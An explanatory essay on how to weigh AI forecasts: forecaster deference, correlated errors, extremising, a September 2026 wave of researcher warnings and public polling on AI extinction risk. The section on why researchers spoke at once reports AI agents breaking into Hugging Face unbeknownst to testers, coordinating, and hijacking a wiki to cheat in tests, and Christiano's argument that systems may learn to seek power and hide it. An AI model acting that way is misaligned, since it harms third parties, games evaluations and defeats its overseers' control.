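Forecasters whose past forecasts were too low have good reason to expect faster progress. This may help explain why LEAP's superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as its experts did. Superforecasters had been more wrong than experts about AI in the 2022 tournament, so they had more to correct. Some of LEAP's superforecasters may not have taken part in the tournament, but many people with similar forecasting habits would have been just as surprised.

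An outsider who trusted the superforecasters and the AI experts equally in 2022 would have put the chance that Bostrom says by 2050 that AGI exists at about 33%, midway between the superforecasters' 20.5% and the experts' 46%. If the benchmark results count as one surprise that favors the experts by a factor of 2.5, the outsider should now give the experts 71% of their trust and the superforecasters 29%, which raises the estimate to 39%. Mistaking the results for four independent surprises would shift almost all of the trust to the experts and raise the estimate to 46%.

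The same weights would raise your estimate of extinction from AI from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even that small rise depends on assuming that people who were right about mathematics tests deserve the same extra credibility about extinction, and both sides of the adversarial collaboration thought that AI's near-term abilities were weak evidence about the risk. Short-run accuracy therefore supports moving to earlier timelines more than it supports raising risk estimates.

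The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the AI experts 9%. The Bayes factor will be 9 in favour of the experts if he has, but only about 1.09 in favour of the superforecasters if he hasn't.

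## AI forecasters who rely on one another

The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts hardly converged during the tournament, but people may copy each other more readily when they already trust one another. In October 2022 Sam Clarke argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that this had happened with AI timelines. His post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suggests that few people who state a timeline have worked it out themselves, and that "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". Someone who hears 2040 from thirty colleagues may then be much more confident in that date than the work of ten people can justify.

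A commenter on the post described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI was about to reach some threshold, because smart people they trusted thought so. He questioned a couple of them and traced the claim through more smart people to Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind. AI reached the threshold about a year later. The dozen reports amounted to roughly one piece of evidence, though a good one, since Hassabis presumably knew what his company was building.

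### Who defers to whom

Clarke also ran a survey to find out who the ten people were, and published the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Ninety-one users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could also name themselves.

Respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. Both answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

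Some of these people also rely on similar assumptions. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster, so three of the five most-named outsiders may be closer to one independent opinion than three. He gave Kokotajlo a cluster of his own, but Kokotajlo has said that he once reached a median of about 2030 by putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet, which had given her about 2050. The twenty-year gap shows that using someone's method doesn't mean adopting their answer, but if the spreadsheet leaves out something important, both dates are wrong for the same reason.

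One reader had hoped the survey would reveal people deferring to each other in a circle, but it had no question about whom the named people deferred to. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names were following the popular ones, which would mean more deference than the answers show. Cotra now says she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they have more hands-on experience with the best systems. Anyone who still defers to Cotra on timelines is therefore partly deferring to those engineers.

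The survey of 91 volunteers is enough to show that many people in this community deferred to Cotra, since she led the other outsiders by a factor of two, but not to estimate what share of AI forecasters did so. Even a random sample of 91 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points around a share of 50%, and this sample was not random. Clarke thought people with views of their own might have been keener to answer, because having such views is "cool". Another commenter suggested that the survey really measures whom people claim to defer to.

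The answer "myself" is particularly doubtful. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Deference on AI timelines* thought they might have answered "myself", then realised that their view came largely from Cotra's dates, Kokotajlo's shorter ones and the mood of the people around them. All of this is weak evidence about the thousands of researchers who answer ESPAI, most of whom may never have read these forums.

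### How many forecasters is a crowd worth?

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same date. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of k unrelated forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/k. If you set the two equal and solve for k, you get the effective number of independent forecasters:

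k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of equivalence and found that the limits "tend to be remarkably low". Here are some values:

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
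| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. The correlation, r, is the variance of the shared part divided by the total variance. If people's own errors are typically 15 years and the shared error is typically 5, r is 25/250, or 0.1. If both are typically 15 years, r is 0.5. Averaging many forecasts cancels out people's own errors but not the shared one, so even a very large crowd will typically be wrong by 5 years in the first case and 15 in the second.

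A survey shows only the disagreement among forecasters, which comes from their individual errors. The error they share stays hidden until the outcome is known, so a narrow confidence interval around ESPAI's average is little evidence that the average is right. Wide disagreement is not reassuring in itself either, because it lowers r by making each forecaster less accurate and leaves the shared error as large as before.

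The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that the errors average zero and follow a joint bell curve. Clemen and Winkler gave the bell curve special attention because it makes the mathematics manageable and is often a reasonable approximation. But it fits AI timelines badly, because some people give dates centuries away. Correlations also vary, and are much higher between two co-authors than between two strangers. The exact numbers in the table therefore matter less than the ceiling.

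The formula also applies when a group of forecasters changes its mind. If ten forecasters all go from 20% to 40% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.8 independent forecasters. In the bell-curve model, raising each one's Bayes factor of 2.67 to the power 1.8 gives a combined factor of about 6, which moves the probability from 20% to 60%.

### What r looks like in practice

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate the formula and list correlations between experts' judgements in several fields: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures shouldn't go straight into the formula, which needs the correlation between the experts' errors. Two excellent forecasters will agree because both are right, and you can only measure their errors when you know the answers.

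In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) compared experts' estimates with the true values, checking whether each expert's middle estimate was too high or too low. The average correlation between experts was 0.55 for eight experts in a nuclear-safety study and 0.32 for five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents. As a rough guide, the formula makes the eight experts worth 1.6 independent ones and the five managers worth 2.2.

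Other panels looked less dependent. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of them, which they thought was fewer than many people would expect. But they found dependence mostly in the panels that had answered the most test questions, so the rest may have provided too little data to detect it.

Nobody seems to have published such a figure for AI forecasters. The tournament results suggest it would be high for questions about AI progress, because superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to all four AI results that occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus could calculate it from resolved questions, though the figure for the 2040s might be higher.

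### When many people copy a few

The loss of accuracy is easy to calculate when forecasters copy one another directly. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 40 copy one forecaster's date, 20 copy a second forecaster's, 20 copy a third's, and 20 work alone. If the 23 original estimates are independent and equally accurate, a plain average of the 100 answers gives 40% of the weight to one forecaster's estimate and is only as accurate as an average of about four independent estimates.

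If the 80 copiers had said whom they were copying, you could have counted each of the 23 original estimates once. This may be the best argument for Clarke's request that people name their sources. Naming a source takes one sentence, and in this example it makes the group's answers almost six times as informative. The benefit is smaller if the 40 chose their forecaster because she is better than the rest, because she then deserves extra weight.

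People who move only halfway towards a leader cause nearly as much trouble as those who move all the way. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts, average them with their own and report the result to somebody who doesn't know who consulted whom. When everyone consults the same number of colleagues, the final average loses nothing, because every original forecast still gets the same weight. Among sparsely connected groups, the loss is greatest when everyone consults only one central person.

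If 100 experts each average their own forecast with that of a central colleague, and she averages all 101, her original forecast gets about half of the total weight. If the original errors were independent, the 101 reports carry about as much information as four independent forecasts, and adding another thousand experts would not help. The problem is concentrated influence, which more conversation could even reduce if people talked to different colleagues. Clarke's survey suggests that in 2022 the network on the two forums had a few very popular centres.

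Copying can also make one person's change of mind look like a gradual trend. Suppose the person with 40 followers moves her forecast ten years earlier. Some followers hear about it within a month, while others repeat her old date for a year or two. Successive surveys will then show timelines getting steadily shorter.

### Extremising

Some forecasting groups extremise their pooled forecasts, or push them further from 50%. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% into about 84%. The idea is that each member has only part of the evidence and is rightly cautious, so the average of their forecasts is more cautious than a forecast based on all the evidence would be.

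*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that in a simple case, where two forecasters are well calibrated and have unrelated information, you should add up their departures from the starting estimate. Suppose everyone first expected to wait 30 years for HLMI. One forecaster learns something about chips and now expects 25 years, and another learns something about algorithms and expects 26. The best combined estimate is 21 years, which is shorter than either forecast and than their average of 25.5. If both had learned the same thing about chips, 21 years would be far too short.

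According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the right amount of extremising should grow with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and shrink when they collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem. AI forecasters often collaborate and share most of their data, and their problem is among the hardest in forecasting. There may be little private information left for extremising to recover.

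Extremising would also distort timelines by narrowing the forecast around the median date. The median itself wouldn't move, because a probability of 50% stays at 50%. In ESPAI's 2023 results, HLMI had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Squaring the odds would lower the 2027 figure to 1.2% and leave the 2047 figure at 50%. Extremising would also make shifts between surveys look stronger. The rise from about 33% to 50% for HLMI by 2047 doubles the odds, and squaring them would turn that into a fourfold increase.

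Making a pooled risk estimate more extreme can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose two people began at 1% for an AI catastrophe, and each found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 10%. Together, their evidence justifies about 55%. Squaring the odds of their pooled 10% gives 1.2%, because this method moves the estimate away from 50% when it should move it away from the 1% where they started. If the same essay had raised both estimates, the combined estimate should stay at 10%.

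### Two forecasters and one model

Two prominent forecasters' revisions in April 2026 show how hard it is to count evidence in practice. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work together at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Both publish forecasts of when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that could take over the programming work at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

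Two people who follow AI for a living both brought their forecast dates forward by roughly a year and a half. But they are co-authors who use the same model and feed it the same measurements of how long a task AI can complete. New measurements will therefore move both dates in the same direction, even if the two never speak to each other.

Suppose Kokotajlo and Lifland had each previously given a 35% chance of an automated coder by what is now his median date. Going from 35% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.86. If they had worked separately on separate data, the two changes together would justify multiplying the odds by about 3.4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the pair counts as 1.1 independent forecasters and the factor falls to 2.0, so Lifland's change adds very little to Kokotajlo's. A reader who had already seen the measurements should use a factor below 2.0, because only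 the two forecasters' interpretation of the data is new to her.

Each forecaster chooses his own settings for the model, and their medians were still about two years apart after the update, so neither is simply repeating the other. Kokotajlo has said that the model sometimes changes his intuitions but that they still play a central role. It would help to know what date the model would have produced in April with the new data and the old settings. The difference between that date and the January one would show the effect of the data, and the rest of the shift would be a change of judgement.

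The April change reversed an earlier one. In 2025 Kokotajlo had put the 50% point for superhuman AI coders, a similar milestone, at mid-2028. He later moved his date to late 2029, and in April 2026 he moved it back. Readers who had followed him to late 2029 should therefore have followed him back, but those who still held his 2025 date had no reason to change it. Anyone who ignored the first change and acted on the second would have ended up with a shorter timeline than his.

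The new task-length data is one piece of evidence. The conclusions Kokotajlo and Lifland each drew from that data and from using the latest systems may be two smaller pieces. People who shortened their timelines because these two had done so add no further evidence.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

People can also defer to a majority that doesn't exist. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers in 2022, asking whether they agreed with a series of disputed statements and how many of their colleagues they thought agreed. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues agreed, but only 17% did.

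Suppose most researchers privately give HLMI a 10% chance by some date but believe that the field thinks 30%. If each answers a survey with a figure halfway between the two, the survey will report 20%. Researchers who read it will take this as evidence that their colleagues are less sceptical than they are, even though their mistake about their colleagues produced some of that evidence and nobody has learned anything about AI.

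That survey predates ChatGPT, so the gap it found may have closed or reversed. LEAP will provide a newer test at the end of 2030, when the institute can compare panelists' forecasts of each other's votes with the actual votes. A faster test would be to have each ESPAI respondent guess the median answer after giving their own.

### For and against deferring

Most people who need an AI timeline can't spend months working one out, so they rely on other people's estimates. There is some evidence that this helps. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports data from one narrow setting in which almost everybody would have gained by giving the crowd's estimate much more weight than their own, and the gain grew with the size of the crowd.

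The forum users of 2022 may also have picked a good forecaster to follow. Wiblin notes in his introduction to an interview with Cotra that she recently came third out of 413 people in a contest to forecast AI developments. Luck must have played some part, and short-term accuracy is an uncertain guide to accuracy about the 2040s, but few of her followers could show a similar record.

Deferring to experts is difficult because they disagree. *AI Timelines*, a discussion held while Kokotajlo was still at OpenAI, asked three people when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people currently do remotely. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median of 40. If you defer, you have to choose an expert without having studied the question, and that choice can change your answer tenfold.

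Deference can also make each person's forecast more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose an ordinary member's guess is typically wrong by 20 years and a specialist's by 8. Each member does better by copying the specialist. But if 100 members give their own guesses and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is typically wrong by only 6.6 years, which is better than the specialist's guess. With a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 14 years, so the group does better by copying the specialist. The harm from deference therefore depends on how independent the members' own guesses would have been, and it is small if they would all have relied on the same few blog posts.

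### Reporting independent impressions

Forecasters can keep most of both benefits by reporting two estimates. One is their independent impression, which is the estimate they would give if they set aside what other people believe, and the other is the estimate they would act on. The estimate they would act on can rely on Cotra or Metaculus as much as they like, while anyone who wants to pool opinions uses the independent impressions. In *broad timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer does part of this by giving a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years and adding that deferring to other experts would not make their timelines much longer.

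In the discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke explains that an independent impression can draw on other people's arguments if you find them convincing. You defer only when you change your view because of who believes something, without engaging with their reasons.

That distinction is hard to maintain. Another commenter points out that when someone tells you AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons, you may think the reasons persuaded you when in fact you trusted the speaker. The arguments you hear are also filtered, because people pass on the ones that support their view. People you distrust can influence you too. A third commenter describes "anti-deference", in which a community hears a critic such as Gary Marcus say that current methods can't produce general AI and becomes more confident that they can.

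The larger limitation is that independent impressions can still share errors. If a hundred people read Cotra's report carefully and find it convincing, none of them is deferring, but all of them will be wrong if the report is. Asking for independent impressions removes the correlation that comes from copying, but not the correlation that comes from reading the same things. To estimate the latter, survey organisers would also have to ask respondents which reports, models and data had influenced them most, which ESPAI's respondents could answer in a minute or two.

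One commenter suggested an experiment that would measure deference more directly. Organisers would ask people for a probability, show them one from an expert in the subject, a professor of something else or a member of the public, and ask again. The commenter wanted to compare the changes with a rule that multiplies the two people's odds, but that rule is only right when the other person's evidence is new and both started from even odds. The experiment would be more useful if the organisers also told some participants that the expert had used a report the participants had already read. Those who understood double counting would then change their probabilities less.

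## Researchers' public warnings and the public's answers

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the people forecasters most often said they deferred to, announced that he had changed his mind about the near-term risk from AI. He did so within two days of a resignation at Anthropic that set off a run of similar warnings. In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, had also said they had come to see it as dangerous. How much a cluster of warnings counts as evidence depends on how many of the people giving them have changed their minds, and why they all spoke at once.

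### Two episodes

On 22 March 2023 an open letter signed by Bengio asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. On 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that he had expected AI to take "decades or centuries", but now thought it might take only a few years.

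The 2026 episode was much faster. Late on 8 September, US time, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces many of the replies with their times. The first of these came 83 minutes after the announcement, from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

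| Date | Who | What they said | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Hinton, Bengio | AI smarter than people may be close | Reported |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon | AI's builders think it could kill everyone by 2030 | None reported |
| 9 September | Hubinger | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | None reported |
| 9 September | Anna Wang, Drake Thomas, Samuel Marks (Anthropic) | Their colleagues or other developers share the fear | None reported |
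| 9 September | Jason Wolfe (OpenAI) | AI could go badly in many ways; no figure for extinction | None reported |
| 9 September | Hinton | 10% within a decade is not unreasonable | Repeats his warnings |
| 9–10 September | Alex Turner (formerly Google DeepMind) | Many researchers think AI could kill everyone | None reported |
| 9–10 September | Christiano | "Meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon | Reported |
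| 12 September | Dario Amodei (head of Anthropic) | AI development should slow down | Repeats his concerns |

Of the ten people who spoke in 2026, only Christiano reported a change of belief. The others mostly described what they and their colleagues already thought. Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" is news to someone who doubted that AI researchers were worried, but Hubinger was not reporting a change of belief.

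Hinton's 10% also adds less evidence than it seems to. He told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", which sounds more like approval of a figure already in circulation than a separate calculation. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. According to IBTimes Australia, he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess".

### What Christiano changed

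Christiano wrote that he now believes there is a meaningful near-term risk, because of the recent growth in AI's abilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports the underlying argument that once AI can do all the work of AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine or ten years, and that the resulting systems may have learned in training to seek power and hide what they are doing.

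In *Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with Patel from autumn 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. According to Inc. Russia (2026), in September 2026 he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He now gives losing control of AI before 2030 the same probability that he gave in 2023 to very advanced AI existing by then.

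Suppose, for illustration, that in 2023 he saw a one in four chance that people would lose control of such systems if they were built. His estimate for losing control by 2030 would then have been just under 4%, and going from there to 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 4.5. People might also lose control of weaker systems than the ones he had in mind in 2023, but he still seems to have raised his estimate a lot.

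Readers may already have much of the evidence behind Paul Christiano's warning. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reports that he called recent incidents with AI systems public evidence for his worries. He may also have private evidence, since he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, but he doesn't base his argument on it.

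In November Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. He spoke of a "high risk" that AI takes over within three years, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of a takeover at about a coin flip if the world builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. "High risk" may be his description of 15%, and the coin flip assumes that nobody takes precautions. September's figures and November's two statements may therefore reflect a single upward revision rather than three.

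### Why did they all speak in the same week?

New evidence is one possible reason. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the researchers running it knowing. Insider.gr, a Greek news site, reports that other companies then disclosed similar incidents, and that OpenAI and METR described how hundreds of agents had coordinated. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Reuters reported on the weekend before Coxon resigned that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests.

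These incidents could explain why researchers were more worried in September than in June, but not why so many waited until 9 September to say so. In the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Coxon suggests that his post spread because people had seen the cyberattacks and had a "latent understanding of the severity of the situation".

The replies may also reflect conformity. Everyone who replied to Coxon had just read him, and many had probably read Hubinger's 10% estimate as well. Some may have raised their own estimates to match, or kept quiet about lower ones.

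Or speaking openly may just have become less socially risky. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what you want or think because you expect social pressure if you are honest. He developed the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), and used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who had privately hated their governments for years.

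Suppose ten researchers all privately put the risk at 10%. One will say so whatever the others do. Another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs nine. The first person speaks, and the other nine follow. Suppose instead that the person who needed one other speaker needs two. The first speaks alone, and the other nine stay silent. Everyone's estimate of the risk is the same in both cases, so the number of public warnings is weak evidence of whether anyone has changed their mind.

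In the kind of wave Kuran describes, followers finally reveal what they know, whereas in an information cascade people stop revealing it as they follow others. Coxon's account fits Kuran's explanation well, since he says executives and senior researchers choose sensible words for the press but "express fear privately". IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also quoted colleagues who called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

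To choose between the explanations you would need private estimates from before and after the resignation:

| Explanation | What the private estimates would show |
|---|---|
| New evidence | A rise after the July incidents and before 8 September, mostly among people who knew the details |
| Conformity | No rise until 8 September, then a move towards the published figures, perhaps with a drift back later |
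| Lower cost of speaking | High estimates all along, with public statements catching up |

Nobody has published such estimates for the staff of AI companies. The nearest substitute is ESPAI, whose respondents are anonymous. By December 2024, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe had risen to 10%. Most of their estimates were not limited to the next decade, so Hubinger's is higher than theirs, but 10% had long been an ordinary figure among researchers.

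The concern was already fairly well known. Hinton had been warning people for three years, and Amodei had put the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. In September, many less famous employees seem to have begun to feel able to say the same under their own names. The best explanation for the timing therefore looks like speaking out had become easier, although Christiano's statement points to new evidence. Conformity can't be ruled out, but Wolfe evidently felt able to resist it, since he replied to Hubinger's 10% by saying he didn't know his own probability of extinction.

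Social pressure can also discourage people from giving low estimates of the risk. An Anthropic employee who puts it at 1% would have been uncomfortable saying so on 9 September.

### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who warn the public have selected themselves, so counting them doesn't show how common their view is. Zeteo found nine experts who spoke out within 72 hours. Suppose the big AI companies employ 5,000 researchers and only 1% of them think AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. That would still be 50 people, more than enough to fill Zeteo's list, and the list would look much the same if the share were 60%.

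Differences in attention further skew which views the public sees. When Zeteo copied the posts, Hubinger's had 40.2 million views and Wolfe's had 506,000. Hubinger posted earlier and holds a more senior job, but shocking numbers also spread more widely than admissions of uncertainty. The public was therefore about 80 times as likely to see Hubinger's 10% figure as to see his colleague Wolfe decline to give one.

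The statements also overlap. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, and the colleagues confirmed it, so counting his report and their replies as separate evidence about the risk would count the same beliefs twice.

Critics of the warnings had no reason to resign or to join the thread. IBTimes Australia reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismisses the percentages as gut feelings. Antena 3 cites Gary Marcus, who expects AI to make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that today's systems are unable to take control of humanity. This is a weaker objection, because Coxon and Hubinger both agree that current models pose little or no extinction risk and are worried about AI that improves itself.

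A warning from a self-selected speaker can still be useful evidence, depending on how much more likely the person would be to give it if the danger were serious than if it were small. Suppose a full-time campaigner would warn you 95% of the time if the danger were serious and 90% of the time if it weren't. Her warning has a Bayes factor of about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of danger. A researcher whose reputation rests on the technology might warn you 10% of the time if the danger were serious and 1% of the time if it weren't. His warning has a Bayes factor of 10, even though he probably wouldn't have given it in either case.

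Hinton in 2023 was close to the second kind, since he left his job to cast doubt on the value of his life's work. Christiano is a mixed case. He has worked on AI safety for years, so some alarm was expected, but in 2023 Patel still described his timelines as relatively modest. Christiano also criticised OpenAI just after joining its nonprofit board. Hubinger admits that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence, which is awkward for him, but his work also seems more important if the risk is high.

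A personal sacrifice is better evidence that a speaker is sincere than that the speaker is right. Coxon's resignation showed that he meant what he wrote, but people can give up a job over a mistaken belief. The reversals that reach the public are also a selected sample. Among thousands of researchers, a few will change their minds in any year, and a newspaper is more likely to report on one who became alarmed than on one who calmed down. Few people heard that six of the eleven worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates of AI risk.

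### What the public told pollsters

On 13–15 September 2026, less than a week after Coxon's post, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the question as asking about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. Of those who answered, 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. A Russian news report, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, says that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none.

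The answers are hard to turn into probabilities. "Almost certain" describes a probability, but a "moderate risk" of extinction might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. The press reports also give no earlier results for the same question, so the poll can't show that Coxon or anyone else changed people's minds.

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. YouGov has one of the few useful series, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. MarketingProfs gives the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the figures for 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares political groups in 2023 and 2026.

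Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 38% in December 2022 and 52% the following August, according to TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*. The June 2025 results are in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reprint of Pew's text. The June 2026 results are in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Gallup (2026) asks about jobs, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a question about harm in daily life.

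| Question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
| The same, liberals only | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| The same, conservatives only | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), about 50% (June 2025) | about half (June 2026) |
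| Gallup: AI will reduce US jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | little different (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

Pew polled the public before and after the 2023 warnings, and concern about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months between the two polls. The first wave of enthusiasm for ChatGPT came in the same period, so the warnings may have had little to do with the rise. Concern then stayed at about half of respondents for three years, although McClain and Park found it rising among young adults.

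Only Quinnipiac's question was asked both before and after September 2026, and the answers hardly changed. That is some evidence against a general surge of alarm, but the question is about daily life, not extinction. YouGov's question would be a better test, but comparing 2023 with 2026 can't show how much of the change came in one week of September. YouGov did report some kind of rise, headlining its 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In that poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

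In YouGov's polls on AI and extinction, almost all the change since 2023 is among liberals. Everyone could read about the same models and incidents, so new evidence alone doesn't explain why conservatives' answers didn't change. Party politics may explain it, since the Center for AI Safety reports that President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax.

Small changes in these polls are often noise. YouGov's June 2025 poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly 6, and the rise from 37% to 43% barely exceeds it. In the June poll, 26% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and six weeks later YouGov (2025) found 32%, with no obvious cause for the change.

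Changes in wording produce far larger swings, so comparing polls that asked different questions doesn't show a trend. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters told *The Argument* in May and June 2026 that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Comparing that figure with Public First's 63% and the 73% who told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival would suggest an enormous rise over one summer. Other comparisons would suggest that concern fell. An early YouGov poll found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with *The Argument*'s 27%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 80% concerned about AI in March, when it asked about AI in general, compared with September's 73%.

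"Concerned" is an especially ambiguous word, because someone can think extinction very unlikely and still be very concerned about it. On 14 April 2023, between the pause letter and Hinton's announcement, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 Americans the better question of how likely extinction was within 10 years and within 50. Asking this again now would show whether the public's estimates have changed. Jain's figures suggest that many people don't hold such estimates very firmly, since a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their two most important issues.

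### Do experts' warnings persuade people?

Half of the people in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A warning from these leaders may still persuade people, but only those who don't see it as advertising, since it seems to run against the leaders' interests.

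Engagious (2026) tested messages that gave the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found these messages fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The result matches the split in YouGov's figures, but it shows which argument people liked, not whether the argument changed their estimates. Liberals may have rated the messages highly because they were already worried.

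A randomised experiment could measure the effect of a warning directly. Half of the participants would read a warning, the other half would read something unrelated, and everyone would then give a probability. The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share who are concerned. Researchers would also need to ask them again a few weeks later, because an effect that fades within minutes can't explain a change in the polls from one year to the next. Other participants could read a survey result, such as the share of researchers who give at least a 10% chance, to show whether people respond to the number of experts or to one memorable expert.

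### LEAP's risk forecasts

LEAP gives a useful comparison, because its panelists didn't volunteer an opinion in the heat of the moment. In the ninth wave, which closed in June 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median answers, from Insider.gr for the forecasts that assume nothing about the pace of AI and from the Forecasting Research Institute for the others:

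| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

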